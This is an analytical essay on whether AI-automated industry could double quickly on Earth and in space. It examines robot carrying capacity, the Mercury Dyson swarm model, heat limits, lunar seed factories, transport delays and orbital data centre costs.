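Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues, in an abstract with no calculations, that the Earth's limited capacity for heat will be a main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments about AI and economic growth, calls it "very unlikely" that physical limits would prevent explosive growth this century, because the economy is so far from them. But the limits it gives as examples, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy for a computation,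 are much further away than the limit on waste heat. The review is probably right that explosive growth could begin, since there is room for five or more doublings. At one doubling a year, though, growth could reach the limits on Earth within a decade.

### How many robots could Earth support?

Davidson and Hadshar claim that the number of robots could be doubling in less than a day before it reached Earth's limit of 10¹⁴, assuming 100 watts per robot. Only their median and aggressive estimates support this claim, because their cautious estimate is a doubling time of a few days.

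That many robots would be crowded, with two for every three square metres of land. Supplying their 10 PW with Binder's panels would take 1.7 times the world's land area. Shulman thinks panels could become about twice as efficient, but they would still need most of the land.

The metal for robots would also run out. If the robots weighed 35 kg each, like Unitree's G1, they would weigh 3.5 trillion tonnes in total, more than ten times the iron in known deposits. Davidson and Hadshar reply that robots could be made of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, as people are. If each weighed 70 kg and had the composition of a human body, they would contain about 1.3 trillion tonnes of carbon. That is more carbon than there is in known reserves of coal, oil and gas, but much less than in the estimated total. So there is probably enough material, but nobody knows how to build such robots.

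The 100 watts also excludes the power used by mines and factories. People today use about 2,250 watts each, counting everything from smelters to cars. If each robot needed as much, the limit would be about 4 trillion robots, or 25 doublings from 100,000 instead of 30.

The starting number matters more. Robots might be far more numerous than 100,000 by the time they can build their own factories, perhaps a billion if carmakers converted their plants. The table shows how short the doubling time would become if it were one year at the start and halved after every three or five doublings:

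| Robots at the start | Power per robot | Doublings left | Final doubling time, halving every three | Halving every five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 W | 30 | 9 hours | 6 days |
| 100,000 | 2,250 W | 25 | 1 day | 11 days |
| 1 billion | 100 W | 17 | 8 days | 5 weeks |
| 1 billion | 2,250 W | 12 | 3 weeks | 10 weeks |

Only the most favourable case stays below a day. The reason, which Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge in a footnote, is that starting closer to the Earth's limits leaves less time to accelerate. The last row is probably the most realistic, because self-replication requires a large industry from the start, and that industry needs power too.

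## How do the authors extend the growth figures to space?

The authors mostly don't extend their growth figures to space. Shulman, Davidson, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how much energy industry could use beyond Earth, but not how quickly it could get there. Binder's models cover only industry on Earth, so his yearly doubling and the four to eight months in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* apply only there. Davidson and Hadshar follow the acceleration of robot production only up to Earth's carrying capacity.

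To estimate a date for industrial growth in space, we need a doubling time, a starting size and an end point, but these authors mostly don't specify the last two. The most detailed model of growth in space is older than all the Earth estimates and uses no economic data.

### How much energy there is

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman first estimates that if industry captured 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, each person alive today would have about a million watts of power. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a body on 100, so machines as efficient as biology could give each person 50,000 artificial minds or 10,000 robots. He then extends the estimate to the rest of the solar system, suggesting an increase by a factor of a million, 100 million or perhaps a billion. The available sunlight would allow a factor of two billion, but he argues that people would stop building once more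 panels and computers were no longer worth the cost. A factor of a billion would give each person 50 trillion artificial minds.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse take the same two steps more briefly. Industry could use 100 times as much energy as now by capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts, and solar farms in space could capture over a billion times that amount. They think output could double every few years or even months, but base that on how fast people make factories and robots today.

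### Counting doublings

If the doubling time stays constant, then

time = doubling time × log₂(final size / starting size).

The world uses about 18 TW and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so industry would have to double 44 times to use all the Sun's energy. The first 13 doublings would raise its energy use to the total sunlight reaching Earth, and the other 31 would have to happen in space. The whole expansion would take 44 years at one doubling a year, or about 1,300 years at the 30-year doubling time of today's national economies.

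Nachtrieb and Smith credit the calculation to the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who found in 1964 that energy use growing at 1% a year would match the Sun's output in 3,200 years. Their own formula gives about 200 years at 15% a year, the growth rate of AI's electricity use.

They also calculate when the speed of light would stop growth beyond the Sun. The number of stars within reach rises with the cube of the distance, so for energy use to grow at rate *r*, the frontier's radius must grow at rate *r*/3. Beyond 3/*r* light years, the frontier would have to move faster than light. This limit is 20 light years at 15% growth and 4.3 light years, about the distance to the nearest stars, for an economy that doubles every year. Yearly doubling could therefore continue until industry had filled the solar system, but not much longer.

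Mass works the same way as energy. Suppose machines weighing 10⁹ kg (a million tonnes) land on Mercury and turn the planet into more machines. Mercury's mass is roughly 10²³ kg, so the machines must multiply by 10¹⁴, which takes 46.5 doublings. At one month each, they would finish in about four years, and at one year each, in about 46. A million tonnes is already a lot to land on another planet, roughly 2,400 times the mass of the International Space Station. The table shows how much a larger or smaller start would change the result:

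| Starting mass | Doublings to 10²³ kg | One month each | Six months each | One year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | 56.5 | 4.7 years | 28 years | 56 years |
| 1 million tonnes | 46.5 | 3.9 years | 23 years | 46 years |
| 1 billion tonnes | 36.5 | 3.0 years | 18 years | 37 years |

Starting with a thousand times as much machinery removes only ten doublings, whereas halving the doubling time halves the total time. With a million tonnes at the start, Binder's doubling times of four to eight months would give a total of 16 to 31 years, and his more cautious 1.2 years would give 56. These figures assume that machines on Mercury could multiply as fast as factories on Earth, which none of his data can show.

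Even a large change in the end point can have about as little effect on the forecast date as a change in the starting mass. Stopping at a thousandth of the Sun's output would still take 34 of the 44 doublings, but would provide more than two million times the energy that Earth receives.

### The Mercury model

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate how long it would take to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing much of its output. They were researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studying why we see no sign of aliens. They argue that a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could launch probes to every reachable galaxy using about six hours of the Sun's energy.

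The authors describe the paper as exploratory engineering, which means looking for designs that known physics allows and that people might plausibly build one day. They assume that humans will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and that any task people can perform can be automated. The second assumption is similar to full automation in the Earth models. They warn that estimating when people could build such machines is much harder than showing that physics allows them.

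Their model begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that launch material into space, factories turn the material into collectors, and the collectors beam power back to Mercury so that the machines can launch more. From their assumptions, we can work out what one square metre of collector contributes:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sunlight at Mercury's distance from the Sun | about 9,000 W |
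| Power delivered back to Mercury (a third) | about 3,000 W |
| Power used for launching (a tenth of that) | about 300 W |
| Material launched, at 9 megajoules per kilogram | about 1,050 kg a year |
| New collectors, at 3.9 kg per square metre | about 270 m² a year |

Each square metre of collector can therefore launch the material for another one in about 33 hours. If that material became a working collector immediately, the swarm would double in less than a day. But Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to process it and put the collectors into the right orbits.

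The five-year figure is a production lag, not a doubling time. During the first five years, the original panels launch material and no new collectors start work. Over the next five, the first new collectors arrive, and the total area rises from 1 km² to about 1,350 km², which is more than ten doublings. Later the cycles overlap and growth becomes steadily exponential. With a payback time of 33 hours and a delay of five years, the formula for payback with a construction delay gives a growth rate of 1.1 a year, so the swarm doubles every 7.6 months. If the doubling time were five years, the 55 doublings from 1 km² to a complete swarm would take 276 years.

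Armstrong and Sandberg find that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The simplified version here gives about the same time if the machines launch only the half of the planet that is suitable for collectors. Launching the rest as well would add about four years. In either case, less than 1% of the collectors would be working when the last material left, and the swarm would need five more years to finish.

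They write that the details are "not all that important", because exponential growth would complete the swarm within a small number of cycles. This is true of some details, but the length of a cycle matters a great deal:

| Change to the model | Doubling time | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 months | 31 years |
| Start with 1,000 km² of panels | 7.6 months | 25 years |
| Collectors deliver a tenth as much power | 11.5 months | 50 years |
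| Processing takes ten years | 14 months | 56 years |
| Processing takes one year | 2 months | 9 years |
| Processing takes three months | 3 weeks | 3 years |

The five-year lag is the least supported number in the model and affects the answer most. Armstrong and Sandberg call their assumptions conservative and point out that five years is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit, but they don't derive the lag from any factory. The lag has to cover everything the model leaves out, including the time to build refineries and collector factories. Robots might do all this in months, but if they first had to build a full set of industries on Mercury, even five years might be too short.

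The starting equipment is also larger than it sounds. One square kilometre of panels would weigh about 4,000 tonnes if it were as light as the later collectors. It would supply 3 gigawatts, enough to launch about a million tonnes of material a year, but Armstrong and Sandberg give no mass for the mines and launchers needed. They assume that this equipment keeps up with the power supply. Binder's energy calculation for a solar grid similarly leaves out most of the economy.

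The collectors are probably heavier than they need to be. Spreading half of Mercury's mass over the swarm would make them equivalent to iron sheets half a millimetre thick, which Armstrong and Sandberg call ample. They expect the real design to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by stiffer struts. If the collectors weighed 100 grams per square metre, like Binder's plastic solar panels, the swarm would need little more than 1% of Mercury's mass.

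### Could Mercury get rid of the heat?

Leaving most of Mercury in place would make the heat easier to manage. The machines would release a lot of heat, and Mercury's surface can radiate it only so fast. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, applies this limit to Armstrong and Sandberg's model and concludes that the work would reach the limit after about two decades. Taking the whole planet apart would then take decades to millennia longer than 31 years.

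At 2,000 K, roughly where iron and rock melt, a planet of Mercury's size radiates about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts. In the model, the collectors would be sending the planet that much power after about 23 years. Taking the planet apart against its own gravity requires at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If the machines produced the same amount of waste heat, radiating it would take about 840 years at 2,000 K or 13,000 years at 1,000 K. Armstrong and Sandberg expect nine-tenths of the power to go to processing and losses, so the heat could be several times greater.

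Processing in orbit would remove most of this heat, and very efficient launchers would also help. But even if the launchers wasted only 1% of the energy, radiating the heat from the surface alone would take about 130 years at 1,000 K, a temperature at which few machines work. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling Mercury's core, but not this one.

So 31 years looks too short for the whole planet, unless the machines carried the heat away to radiators far larger than Mercury. Heat is a much weaker objection to a partial swarm, because by the time the surface reached 2,000 K, the collectors would already be delivering about 400 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Asteroids would be easier to cool, because small bodies have more surface area for their mass.

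### Exporting industry or growing a seed

Industry could expand into space in two ways. Industry on Earth could first grow very large and then export machines, so that a rich economy supports the expansion from the start. Davidson, MacAskill and Moorhouse seem to have this in mind, since they write about countries and companies that already lead the world. Alternatively, people could send a seed factory, a first set of machines that builds more machines from local material. The panels on Mercury are part of such a seed factory.

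*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes seed colonies on Mercury, on Mars or in the asteroid belt, where astronauts would guide and closely monitor the machines. During each doubling time, a colony would use material from the site to double its electric power and the mass of its machinery. It might need expensive equipment from Earth at first. According to the paper, a fully robotic factory that could copy itself is beyond current technology and might be built only in the very distant future, by a civilisation that already had a Dyson swarm. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, self-copying robots have to come before the swarm, because they build it.

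*Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson Sphere* has a much more modest goal. Factories on Mars would make over 5.5 billion satellites, and electromagnetic launchers would put them into orbit around the planet. Construction could start by 2040, and within 50 years the swarm would generate 18.35 TW, as much power as the world used in 2019. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would pass that level after little more than ten years, partly because sunlight is about 15 times stronger at Mercury than at Mars. The abstract gives the swarm an efficiency of 0.74–2.77% of the Sun's output. That figure can't describe the same satellites, because 18.35 TW is about five parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

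The two routes differ less than it seems. Suppose Earth sends a steady *m* tonnes of machines a year to an industry in space that grows at rate *g*. Over many doublings, the deliveries together add no more than a single delivery of *m*/*g* tonnes at the start. If the industry doubles every year, that is about 17 months of deliveries. Machines that arrive ten years after the first have missed ten doublings, so they contribute about a thousandth as much.

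Even the launch date might not matter much. If Earth's industry is also doubling every year, waiting a year lets it send twice as much machinery for the same share of its output, which exactly makes up for the lost year of growth in space. Launching early brings the end date forward only if industry grows faster in space than on Earth. But once Earth's industry stops growing, each further year of waiting delays the end date by a year, and at one doubling a year, Earth's industry could reach its limits within a decade.

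Exports from Earth would matter for longer if the seed couldn't make everything it needed. If 1% of the growing industry's mass, such as chips and precision parts, always had to come from Earth, Earth would have sent 10 trillion tonnes by the time the industry weighed 10¹⁸ kg, a few millionths of Mercury's mass. Reaching the very large end points therefore requires a seed that eventually makes all its own parts, however rich the economy that launched it.

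### Launch dates, starting sizes and end points

Few of these works provide everything that the doubling formula needs:

| Work | Launch date | Starting size | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, 80,000 Hours interview | Not stated | Not stated | Perhaps a billion times what industry could use on Earth |
| Davidson, Forethought essay | When the technology allows it | A leading country's economy, with no mass | All the Sun's energy |
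| MacAskill and Moorhouse, on the industrial explosion | Not stated | Not stated | Over a billion times the energy available on Earth |
| Nachtrieb and Smith | None; growth continues from today | World energy use, about 20 TW | All the Sun's energy |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | Not stated | 1 km² of panels, plus machinery of unknown mass | All of Mercury |
| *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson Sphere* | By 2040 | Includes 4.17 km² of mirrors on Mars | 18.35 TW |

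Armstrong and Sandberg expect people to have self-copying machines and AI at some point in the next few millennia, so they don't tie their 31 years to calendar dates. Nachtrieb and Smith start from the present, but their formula describes demand for energy and doesn't include the machines that would have to build the collectors.

The Mars proposal includes a date, but its end point is only the first of about 45 doublings between today's energy use and the Sun's output. Anyone who says a Dyson swarm would take "decades" is therefore choosing at least one of the inputs themselves.

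### Seizing unclaimed resources

In his Forethought essay, Davidson suggests that a country could dominate the world economically by taking unclaimed resources, especially solar energy in space. He argues that a temporary lead in technology, wealth or military power might be enough to take everything in the solar system. The country would then control over 99.9% of all resources, and could plausibly go on to control those beyond the solar system.

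Davidson says the key uncertainty is whether one country would take all the new resources. A country with 60% of the world's output might get only 60% of them, particularly if other countries realised that letting it take more would leave them at its mercy. But it might credibly promise to respect their sovereignty, or gain a lasting advantage by arriving first. He finds a winner-takes-all outcome plausible but doesn't try to settle the question.

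Even if each country claimed only a share of space proportional to its economic output, space could make a temporary lead permanent. Davidson imagines that the United States has 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Without space, other countries would eventually catch up, once there was nothing left to invent. If the United States claimed 90% of the solar system before then, it would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology.

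The doubling calculation can show roughly how large a head start would have to be. Suppose two countries have 60% and 40% of world output, send machines to space in that proportion and double them equally fast. Their shares stay at 60% and 40% however large the industry becomes. For the larger country to reach 99%, its lead must grow 66-fold, which takes six doublings:

| Doubling time in space | Head start needed to go from 60% to 99% |
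|---|---|
| One month | 6 months |
| 7.6 months (the Mercury model) | 3.8 years |
| One year | 6 years |

So the faster machines multiply, the more likely a winner-take-all outcome becomes. A six-month lead seems quite possible, but a six-year lead would be much harder to keep, because a rival able to build self-copying factories could see what was happening and launch its own. The latecomer could also start with a larger seed, though the seed would have to be 64 times as large to cancel a delay of six doublings.

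A small difference in speed could matter as much as a head start. If the larger country's machines doubled in 10% less time, its lead would grow 25-fold over the 46.5 doublings of the Mercury example, and its share would rise from 60% to 97%. But the difference would have to last for the whole expansion. A rival that copied the better design halfway through would end up with about 12% instead of 3%. Davidson considers this kind of copying the strongest objection to his argument about growth on Earth.

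Both calculations assume that the countries never interfere with each other. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest they might, because a company or country that quickly put large solar farms in space could be hard to dislodge even if its legal claim was doubtful. They recommend starting work now on a legal framework for property claims beyond Earth.

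## Would industry in space double as fast as industry on Earth?

Industry in space would probably not double as fast at first. Sunlight in space is stronger and steadier than on the ground, but a factory on the Moon or an asteroid would have to use unfamiliar raw materials, get rid of its heat by radiation and wait longer for deliveries. Studies of self-copying factories in space use doubling times of three months to about a year, but these are mostly targets or assumptions, and none comes from data on working factories.

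### More sunlight

At Earth's distance from the Sun, a solar panel facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts per square metre. A satellite in a dawn–dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, is in sunlight almost all the time. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a panel there produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground.

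The advantage of a panel in orbit is probably slightly larger than Forethought estimates. The solar industry normally measures capacity factors against 1,000 watts, so a good ground site with a capacity factor of 20–30% averages 200–300 watts. Forethought applies those percentages to 1,361 watts instead. With the lower ground figure, the panel in orbit gets about four to six times as much. It also needs no batteries for the night, which Forethought estimates make up 69% of the cost of a ground plant that runs around the clock on solar power alone.

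Other places in the solar system get much less sunlight, or much more. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, model an industry that starts on the Moon. They estimate that solar plants could run 70% of the time on high ground near the lunar poles, but only 40% nearer the equator, where the night lasts two weeks. The table uses those percentages and assumes that panels in space always face the Sun:

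| Place | Average sunlight (W/m²) | Raw materials |
|---|---|---|
| Good desert site on Earth | 200 | Concentrated ores, air, water, fuels |
| Dawn–dusk orbit around Earth | about 1,290 | None |
| Moon, near the equator | about 540 | Oxygen, silicon and metals in the soil |
| Moon, high ground near a pole | about 950 | The same, with ice nearby |
| Asteroid belt, at the distance of Ceres | about 180 | Metals, water, carbon |
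| Orbit at Mercury's distance | about 9,000 | Mercury's rock and iron |

Metzger and colleagues want industry to move to the asteroid belt, which gets no more sunlight than a desert on Earth. They acknowledge that industry there would need much larger solar collectors.

Even unlimited energy would speed up growth by only a limited amount. In Binder's model, free energy would cut the US economy's doubling time to five and a half months, from at least 1.4 years with today's solar plants. Perfect sunlight could therefore make industry grow about three times as fast as it would with ordinary solar panels on Earth.

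### Getting rid of heat

Factories on Earth cool their machines with air and water. In a vacuum, heat can leave only as radiation, and a surface at absolute temperature *T* gives off

*P* = *εσT*⁴

watts per square metre, where *σ* is a constant and *ε* measures how well the surface radiates. Because of the fourth power, hot things are much easier to cool. Forethought calculates how much heat a white panel that radiates from both sides could shed near Earth, after subtracting the sunlight and infrared it absorbs:

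| Panel temperature | Heat shed (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| 20°C | 633 |
| 40°C | 866 |
| 80°C | 1,485 |
| 150°C | 3,208 |

These figures are about 50 watts too high because the calculation assumes that white paint reflects Earth's infrared as well as it reflects sunlight, but the error makes little difference. At 1,000 K (roughly 730°C), the same panel would shed about 100,000 watts per square metre, so a smelter could get rid of its heat quite easily. Chips are harder to cool because they have to stay below about 85°C.

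Forethought thinks that carbon-fibre radiators could shed 175–360 watts per kilogram, including their pipes and pumps, compared with 13 for those on the International Space Station. Radiators that light would make up only 2–5% of the cost of a data centre in orbit, but nobody has flown them at the necessary scale. In a study of the technology's readiness, BCG (2026), a consultancy, names cooling and maintenance as the two main bottlenecks. Both could be right, since Forethought estimates what the radiators would cost once they exist and BCG asks how soon they will be ready.

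But radiators are a small part of a data centre's cost because its chips are so expensive. An industry that copies itself is limited more by how long its solar panels take to generate the energy used to make the radiators. Each square metre of a panel like the one in Binder's solar design would deliver about 270 watts in orbit and weigh 100 grams. If the machines it powered ran at room temperature, shedding their heat would take 0.8 to 1.6 kg of radiator, about 8 to 16 times the weight of the panel. Even if carbon fibre took no more energy to make than aluminium, about 76 megajoules per kilogram, the panel would need two and a half to five days to generate the energy used to make the radiators alone. Binder's complete system on the ground needs about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. So heat wouldn't rule out fast growth in space, but it would cancel much of the advantage of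 stronger sunlight.

Radiation damage looks less important. Forethought assumes that cheap silicon solar cells lose 8% of their power each year in orbit, so a plant designed to last five years must start with about 50% more capacity than it needs. But if the number of panels doubled every year, most of them would be new, and the average loss would be only about 11%. Google tested one of its AI chips with a proton beam and found no permanent failures at doses up to 20 times what the chip would receive in five years behind shielding at an altitude of 550 km. The Moon and the asteroids are outside the magnetic field that protects such low orbits, so chips there would probably need more shielding.

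### Unfamiliar raw materials

About two-thirds of the weight of Binder's panel is plastic, which consists of carbon and hydrogen. Supplying one terawatt in orbit would take about 250,000 tonnes of this plastic. Carbon and hydrogen are scarce in lunar soil, and in the 1990s the engineer Robert Zubrin cited this as one reason a manufacturing colony on the Moon would be impractical.

Metzger and colleagues reply that researchers have since found ice near the Moon's poles that contains hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen. They would use it to make plastics and rubber for seals and insulation. But they call it a limited resource and want to move industry to the asteroids as quickly as possible. Their solar cells avoid the problem because small machines make them mainly from lunar soil. A solar panel in space also doesn't need protection from rain or wind, so designers might replace most of the plastic.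 The panel would still have to withstand ultraviolet light.

Metals are a bigger obstacle to applying Binder's growth rates in space. In his tables, a steelworks buys iron ore, coal and a lot of services from other industries, and gets air for free. The Moon has no coal or air. It also has no running water, which has helped to concentrate many metals into ores on Earth. Lunar iron and aluminium are mostly bound to oxygen in mixed minerals, so a refinery would have to separate them by other means, such as an electric current.

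Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar refineries to make poor "mongrel alloys". Machines built from these would have to be 2.5 times as heavy as the originals, though better metals would bring the weight back to normal by the fourth generation. As a rough estimate, if every machine and building took 2.5 times as much work to make, the doubling time in Binder's free-energy case would rise by the same factor, from five and a half months to about 14. Crude materials alone could therefore cancel the whole benefit of free energy, at least for the first few generations.

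The refinery in the model may also be too efficient. It uses 10 kilowatts to produce 3.15 kg an hour, or about 11 megajoules per kilogram. That is enough for iron, but separating aluminium from oxygen takes at least 29 megajoules per kilogram, however good the process. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight would supply additional heat, but the model doesn't include a figure for it.

Some asteroids would be better than Earth in this respect because they contain metallic iron and nickel, which would need little or no smelting. Mercury has more iron than all the asteroids together, but most of it is in a core beneath roughly 400 km of rock.

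### Designs for a seed factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a lunar factory that could build copies of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton seed factory that would use only local resources and established ways of processing materials. It would first expand until it could do everything needed to copy itself. After that, the designers wanted it to produce its own weight in machinery every year.

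The 100-ton mass and one-year replication time were both starting points for the design. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey, explains that the team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly deliver that mass, about that of four Apollo landers, to the Moon. The team roughly estimated the mass and power each part of the factory would need, but nobody built the factory or measured how fast it could work.

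The study's main engineering question was closure, or whether a factory can supply all the materials, parts and assembly methods it needs. Freitas and Gilbreath note that replication is easy if the parts are complicated enough, since a robot that only has to put a fuse into another robot could be said to reproduce. A lunar factory would have to start from soil. The team proposed finding the gaps in what the factory could make and closing them one at a time.

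*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* shows why the designers wanted replication, using the example of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-ton factory that didn't copy itself would take 6,000 years. If it doubled every year for 12 years and then switched to making solar cells, the job would take about 13.5 years in total.

Another proposal from the same year was much faster. The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a lunar installation that would copy itself in 90 days with about four tons of parts from Earth. After the first copy, the installations would send 4,700 tons of lunar material into space each year. Six more doublings, taking less than two years, would raise that to 300,000 tons a year. One author checked the processing plant's assumed output on a visit to Japan and found it well within normal industrial practice. This is useful evidence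 about one machine, but it doesn't show that a lunar refinery could work at the same rate.

### The Metzger model

Metzger and colleagues modeled in more detail how such an industry might develop, in a paper first published in 2012 in the *Journal of Aerospace Engineering*. Their model starts with 7.7 tonnes of equipment, including excavators, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. People on Earth would control the robots at first, despite a communication delay of about two and a half seconds.

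This first set can't copy itself. It makes a cruder set, which makes a better one, and so on for six generations, each lasting two years. The authors compare this to starting with the machinery of the 1700s and working up to the present, with the advantage that engineers on Earth already know how everything works. Results for two cases are:

| | Full speed | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Landed from Earth | 41 tonnes | 12 tonnes |
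| Industry at the end | 40,000 tonnes | 156 tonnes |
| Humanoid robots at the end | 100,000 | 60 |

Growing from 41 to 40,000 tonnes takes ten doublings, or about one a year. If the industry doubled half as fast, it would end up less than a two-hundredth of the size. Differences in sunlight also compound. Moving from a site with power 70% of the time to one with power 40% of the time cuts output by a factor of 1.75, and after five generations the difference could be about 16-fold. The paper's model also gives a more than tenfold reduction.

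The printers have an even larger effect. Each set has eight, and the full-speed case assumes that each one makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour. When the authors wrote, commercial printers made only 0.10–0.15 kg of metal or plastic an hour. If a set has power 70% of the time, the time it takes to print its own weight, or the weight of a cruder copy, is:

| Output per printer | Copy of equal weight | Copy 2.5 times as heavy |
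|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg an hour | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 0.5 kg an hour | 4 months | 9 months |
| 1 kg an hour | 2 months | 5 months |

The full model gives up to ten years per generation at the slowest speed. Adding more printers doesn't help much, because the next generation has to include them too. A 300 kg printer that makes 0.1 kg an hour and runs 70% of the time needs about six months just to print its own weight. Metzger and colleagues say about three months, which fits their smaller, 169 kg printer. They suggest printing moulds and casting the parts, which they think could easily reach 1 kg an hour. That seems reasonable, since industry already casts metal parts in bulk. However, the refinery in the first set produces only about 0.4 kg of metal an hour for each printer.

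The paper calls its assessment "very rough" and leaves out the cost of developing the machines. Some of the equipment is based on excavators and oxygen plants that the research team and its collaborators had tested, but only on Earth, including on a Hawaiian volcano. Nobody has yet made machine parts from lunar soil on the Moon.

They assume that the lunar industry triples its energy use every year once it becomes independent, a doubling time of 7.6 months. At that rate, it would use more energy than the United States after 11 years and a million times more after another 12 or so. This extrapolation is much weaker than the rest of the model because it assumes that the growth rate stays constant while industry moves to the asteroid belt, where sunlight is less than a fifth as strong as on the Moon's polar heights.

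An article in the *Space Solar Power Review* (1982) had already objected that no real economy had ever grown as fast as these plans require. Its best example was Japan, at about 10% a year, and the limit seemed to be how much people could produce. Full automation would remove that limit, so the objection is less convincing now, but the lack of precedents still makes the rate hard to estimate.

Metzger still supports the plan. Fortune's *Yes We Can Build Industry in Space and We Should Start Now* (2016) reports nearly the same figures, with 12 tons growing to 150, but says that self-sufficiency could take "only a few decades", compared with about 20 years in the original paper. In a later series of posts, described in Space Settlement Progress' *Rapid bootstrapping for faster ignition of off-Earth industry development*, Metzger argues that rapid bootstrapping is the best of three ways to develop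 space industry.

### Parts that still come from Earth

A factory that makes 99% of its own mass can grow quickly only while it is small. Suppose the other 1% consists of chips and precision parts, and rockets deliver 1,000 tonnes of them a year. The industry can then add at most 100,000 tonnes a year, which would double an industry of 100,000 tonnes but expand one of a million tonnes by only 10%. The 1980 plan with a 90-day doubling time has the same problem. Its four tons of parts per copy add up to about 500 tons over seven doublings, half of it in the last 90 days. Rockets could deliver more each year if industry on Earth were growing too, but in the long run the space industry could grow no faster than its deliveries. Metzger and colleagues therefore aim to make 90% of electronics on the Moon in the third generation and 100% by the sixth. They warn that within a few decades even tiny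 computer chips would become too expensive to launch. But chip factories are heavy and complex, and they simply assume that robots will be able to build them on the Moon.

### Longer journeys

Transport slows growth in the same way as a construction delay, so the same formula applies. If an economy with only one industry would grow at rate *g*₀ without delays, and everything it makes first spends *L* years in transit, the growth rate *g* satisfies

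*g* × *e*^(*gL*) = *g*₀.

The table gives the resulting doubling times for three typical journeys. It is an illustration of how much delays could matter, because no real industry would send everything it made on such a journey:

| Journey | Time in transit | One-year doubling becomes | Six-month doubling becomes | One-month doubling becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 3 days | 1.0 years | 6.1 months | 1.1 months |
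| Earth's orbit to Mercury's | 0.3 years | 1.2 years | 8.1 months | 2.6 months |
| Earth's orbit to that of Ceres | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 13 months | 6.0 months |

Distance therefore hardly matters for an industry that doubles every year, unless its suppliers are as far away as the asteroid belt. But it would greatly slow the fastest growth, which depends on factories being close together. Even if only a tenth of the machinery had to travel for 0.3 years, a one-month doubling time would rise to about a month and a half.

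Transport also uses up materials. Metzger and colleagues plan to send 72 tonnes of equipment from the Moon to the asteroid belt in six spacecraft, which would burn about 1,400 tonnes of hydrogen and oxygen, or nearly 20 kg for each kilogram delivered. Making that 20 kg of propellant from water would take at least 250 megajoules, about 20 times the energy needed to make a kilogram of steel on Earth. More efficient engines would use less propellant, but the trip would usually take longer.

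Making nearly everything in one place would be best, but few places have all the materials needed. Metzger and colleagues expect robots to trade between zones, because metals are mostly in the asteroid belt and ices mostly further out. The asteroid belt may have enough of both for a complete industry, but the asteroids are far apart, so trips between them could still take months.

### Launch costs and orbital data centres

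Companies are planning to put AI data centres in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful. In early 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data centre satellites. Their chips and panels would come from ordinary factories on Earth, so the satellites help show how much it costs to send machinery to space, but not how fast a factory there could copy itself.

Forethought calculates that launch costs would have to fall from about $1,500 per kilogram to about $250 for a solar array in orbit to cost the same as a ground plant with solar panels, batteries and a backup gas turbine. An array like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites weighs about 17.6 kg for each kilowatt of steady power and costs about $1,200 to make. Launching it at $250 per kilogram would add $4,400, for a total of $5,600, the same as the ground plant. Without the gas turbine, the ground plant would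 cost about $20,300, and the array would be cheaper once launch costs fell below about $1,100 per kilogram.

A complete data centre in orbit also needs radiators and satellites, so it is cheaper than one on Earth only at lower launch costs. For one gigawatt over five years, Forethought estimates $37–43 billion on Earth and $48 billion in orbit at a launch cost of $250 per kilogram. With lighter servers and launch at $100 per kilogram, the orbital centre would cost $35 billion. The chips account for $25.6 billion in every case.

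Whether costs fall that far depends on Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, and on how often each one can fly:

| How often Starship flies | Cost per kilogram to orbit |
|---|---|
| Once | about $475 |
| Booster ten times, upper stage once | about $228 |
| Both ten times | about $93 |
| Both 25 times | about $51 |
| Both 100 times | about $19 |

According to Forethought, Starship had flown 11 times by early 2026. SpaceX had caught several boosters and reflown one, but had not yet caught or reused the upper stage, whose heat shield must survive more than 1,400°C. The company aimed to finish development by late 2026. Forethought expects orbital data centres to become competitive within three to five years if this goes to plan, but thinks they are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030.

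In Forethought's slow scenario, rockets put about 4 gigawatts into orbit in 2031. In its fast scenario, as much as 100 gigawatts is running by the end of 2030. The difference comes mostly from how many rockets SpaceX builds and how soon each can fly again, and Forethought says it has few good precedents for either. Bain's *Orbital Data Centers Beyond the Grid* calculates that one gigawatt would take about 1,000 launches a year with SpaceX's current Falcon 9, whereas Forethought's slow scenario implies about 270 Starship launches.

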